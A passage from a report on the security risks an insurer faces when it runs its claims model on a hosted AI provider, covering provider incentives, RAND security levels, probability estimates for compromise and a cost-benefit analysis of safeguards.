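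A provider also has little commercial reason to prevent losses that fall on others. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual AI companies can't justify commercially. If a takeover would cost a provider $50 million and its customers $500 million, a provider that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

### What the fear of lost business can prevent

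*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, discussed earlier, relies on the provider's need to keep its customers' trust. *VeriML* (2019) makes the related assumption that companies training models for others are "malicious but rational", meaning that they cheat only if doing so makes them money.

That assumption leads to a simple condition. A rational provider cheats if

G > d × B

Cheating is profitable for a provider when the savings (G) exceed the chance that customers catch it (d) multiplied by the business it would then lose (B). Suppose a provider could save $60,000 by quietly compressing the insurer's model to 8 bits per weight. If the chance of detection is 10% and the contract is worth $400,000, the expected loss is only $40,000, so the provider profits by cheating. Frequent audits raise d, so reputation protects customers much better when they audit the service often.

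The penalty for a security failure isn't always large either. Zeabur is closing, but Fireworks AI, after two breaches, was negotiating funding that could raise its valuation. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, puts the valuation at $17.5 billion in July and the possible new one at $30 billion to $40 billion.

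Fear of losing customers can also make a provider less open. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how its key was stolen. In November it admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The provider's reputation also matters little to many of the people who could attack it. A corrupt employee can sell a copy of the insurer's weights and leave the provider to deal with the consequences. A foreign intelligence service doesn't care whether the provider keeps its customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to make money. Subcontractors have reputations of their own, but the insurer may not know who they are and can't easily take its business away from them.

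### Which attackers a provider can stop

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights divides security into five levels, according to the strongest attacker each level should be able to stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: skilled individuals looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal groups and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable state hackers
- Level 5: the same states' highest-priority operations

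The levels make it easier to test a claim of good security. A provider that reliably stops criminals may deserve the insurer's trust but still be unable to protect a model that a major government wants.

Gekker and colleagues (2026) give a discouraging assessment of the upper levels. They write that AI laboratories face state threats that no single company can address, and that the industry has not yet adopted systematic security practices. The people they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring such attacks as the top priority. If the assessment is right, a developer can't reach level 5 without government help. It covers the whole industry, so it doesn't establish what level a particular company has reached.

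Level 3 may not be enough for the insurer if the same platform also hosts a model that governments want. A claims model is of little interest to a foreign government, but the insurer would still be exposed to attacks aimed at the other model. The levels also concern only theft of the weights, so a provider could protect the weights well and still fail to notice that somebody is changing answers at the gateway.

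### What the lack of known cases can establish

None of the cases above is a confirmed full compromise of a major cloud, which is some evidence that such events are rare. The strength of that evidence depends on how many years of operation it covers and how likely it is that someone would have discovered a compromise.

Suppose 20 large providers have each operated for ten years, which gives 200 provider-years. If each provider has a 1% chance of full compromise a year, the chance of no cases at all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, that rises to about 98%. A clean record therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of about seven, provided that every compromise becomes public.

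If only one in five full compromises becomes public, a yearly probability of 1% per provider gives about a 67% chance of no public cases in 200 provider-years. Such a record favours the lower estimate of 0.01% by a factor of only about 1.5, which barely helps in choosing between the two. Even with perfect detection, 200 provider-years without a case can't rule out a yearly probability as high as 1.5%, because the chance of seeing no cases would be about 5% (0.985²⁰⁰). Confirming a probability as low as 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 provider-years without a case.

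Full compromise is also the intrusion investigators are most likely to miss, because the attacker controls the logs. Many of the attackers McCarthy and Ramati describe were easy to notice because their automated tools tried large numbers of passwords and put words such as "pentest" (short for "penetration test", a type of security test) in the names of the accounts and programs they created. A careful intruder with full control would leave far less evidence.

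### Harms that need less than full control

A single captured server or stolen account can be enough for theft, tampering or deletion, so the insurer should ask how likely any such compromise is, not just how likely full compromise is.

Suppose the yearly probability is 0.01% for full compromise, 1% for the capture of a server that runs the model, and 3% for the theft of an account that can manage it. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

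1 − 0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.04, or 4%

In this example, the insurer is about 400 times as likely to suffer a serious compromise of any kind as a full one, so eliminating the risk of full compromise would hardly change its total risk.

A stolen key can cost its owner a lot of money even if it gives the attacker no power over the model. Infobae describes two companies whose keys leaked through one of the affected platforms. Attackers made about 800,000 calls with one key in 30 hours and about 1.7 million with the other in 13 hours. Together, the calls would have cost more than $100,000 at list prices. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports a worse case, in which more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The attacker was supplying a service that resold access to AI models for about $60 a month.

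### Whether self-hosting is safer

If the insurer ran the model on its own machines, it wouldn't have to trust a provider, but it would have to defend those machines itself. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoy servers running LiteLLM, Ollama and other programs that organisations use for their own AI services. Over 90 days, attackers persistently targeted these servers with tools adapted to the individual programs.

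Many organisations are poorly prepared for this. According to Techzine's *Wiz: AI is infrastructure, even if not everyone realizes it yet*, at least 90% of the cloud environments Wiz analysed run self-hosted AI software. In a 2025 Wiz survey, a quarter of respondents couldn't see which AI services were running in their environment. Datadog found that the median number of serious flaws in its customers' cloud workloads rose from 4 in May 2026 to 16 in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Datadog attributes the rise to advanced AI models, which have made flaws easier to find.

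These figures show that self-hosted systems are exposed, but they don't compare how often attackers break into self-hosted and hosted models. Wiz and Datadog also sell security products. Still, an insurer with a small technical team would probably be less safe hosting a model itself than using one of the largest clouds. The choice between self-hosting and a young inference company is less clear.

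Sharing a provider can lower each customer's risk, but it also means that one failure can affect every customer at once. Suppose 1,000 insurers run their own models and each has a 3% chance of a breach in a year. About 30 will have one, mostly at different times. If all 1,000 use a provider with a 0.5% annual chance of full compromise, the expected number falls to five a year. In most years no insurer has a breach, but if the provider is compromised, all 1,000 do. Each must then compete with 999 others for replacement GPUs and outside investigators.

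#### Faster detection and repair

Large providers can fix a flaw for all their customers at once. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Microsoft Entra ID Vulnerability* dates Mollema's report to 14 July 2025 and Microsoft's fix to 17 July. Customers didn't have to do anything. If each organisation had run its own copy of the software, some would probably have stayed vulnerable for months.

Providers can also see patterns that no single customer can. After the State Department's warning in 2023, Microsoft found 21 other affected organisations and worked to identify and notify the victims in the US government. Hugging Face used an AI model to examine the attackers' actions and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The company had to run an open model on its own servers because the commercial models it tried first blocked the material as dangerous.

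These advantages depend on somebody noticing the problem. Microsoft acted quickly in 2025 after a researcher reported the problem to it, and it began its 2023 investigation after a customer's warning. Zeabur also learned of its August intrusion from an outside report. Fast repair helps most against outages and altered predictions, because these harms grow each day. It does little against theft of the insurer's model, which can take only 19 minutes.

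### When a small probability justifies a safeguard

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris define risk exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. They use this to argue that most companies shouldn't pay for robust models, which resist adversarial examples but cost more to train and are usually less accurate. They calculate that if a normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting training costs.

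Their argument concerns attacks on the model itself, but the same arithmetic works for safeguards against a compromised platform. If a compromise has probability p a year and a safeguard would avoid a loss of L, the safeguard is worth its yearly cost C when

p × L > C

The break-even probability is C / L. Raff and colleagues point out that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. For example, a borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a criminal may already have moved it abroad.

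The insurer can use this to compare three safeguards. The yearly costs below are assumptions:

- An encrypted outside copy of the model costs $2,000. If the attacker deletes the platform's copy, the insurer can restart in three days instead of two weeks, even without reserved GPUs. This avoids 11 days of wrongly approved small claims at $250,000 a day, or $2.75 million.
- Rechecking every large payment daily costs $100,000 in staff and computing time. It exposes the fraud ring after one day instead of 30, which saves $5.8 million.
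- A trusted execution environment with an outside key service costs $200,000. It avoids a leak of the model and customers' claims, which the insurer expects would cost $15 million.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Break-even probability | Expected saving at 0.01% | At 1% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside copy | $2,000 | 0.07% | $275 | $27,500 | $110,000 |
| Daily rechecking | $100,000 | 1.7% | $580 | $58,000 | $232,000 |
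| Trusted execution environment | $200,000 | 1.3% | $1,500 | $150,000 | $600,000 |

If the four layers are independent, the probability of compromise is 0.01% and none of the safeguards is worth buying. If the layers share an administrator credential, the probability rises to 1% and only the outside copy is worth buying. Including lesser compromises raises it to 4%, which makes all three safeguards worth buying. The result therefore depends less on how much the insurer trusts its provider than on whether the insurer accounts for shared credentials and partial compromise.

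The table favors the safeguards by assuming that every compromise would cause the whole loss. Some attackers would copy the model without changing its predictions. If only one compromise in four led to payment fraud, the expected saving from daily rechecking at 4% would fall to $58,000, and the rechecking would no longer be worth $100,000. The outside copy would be worth buying even if only one compromise in fifty led to deletion. It also protects against accidents, such as an administrator deleting the wrong account, which the table leaves out.

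The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $15 million as no worse than a certain loss of $150,000. A company that couldn't survive losing $15 million should be willing to pay more than $150,000 to avoid that risk, for the same reason the insurer's own customers buy insurance.
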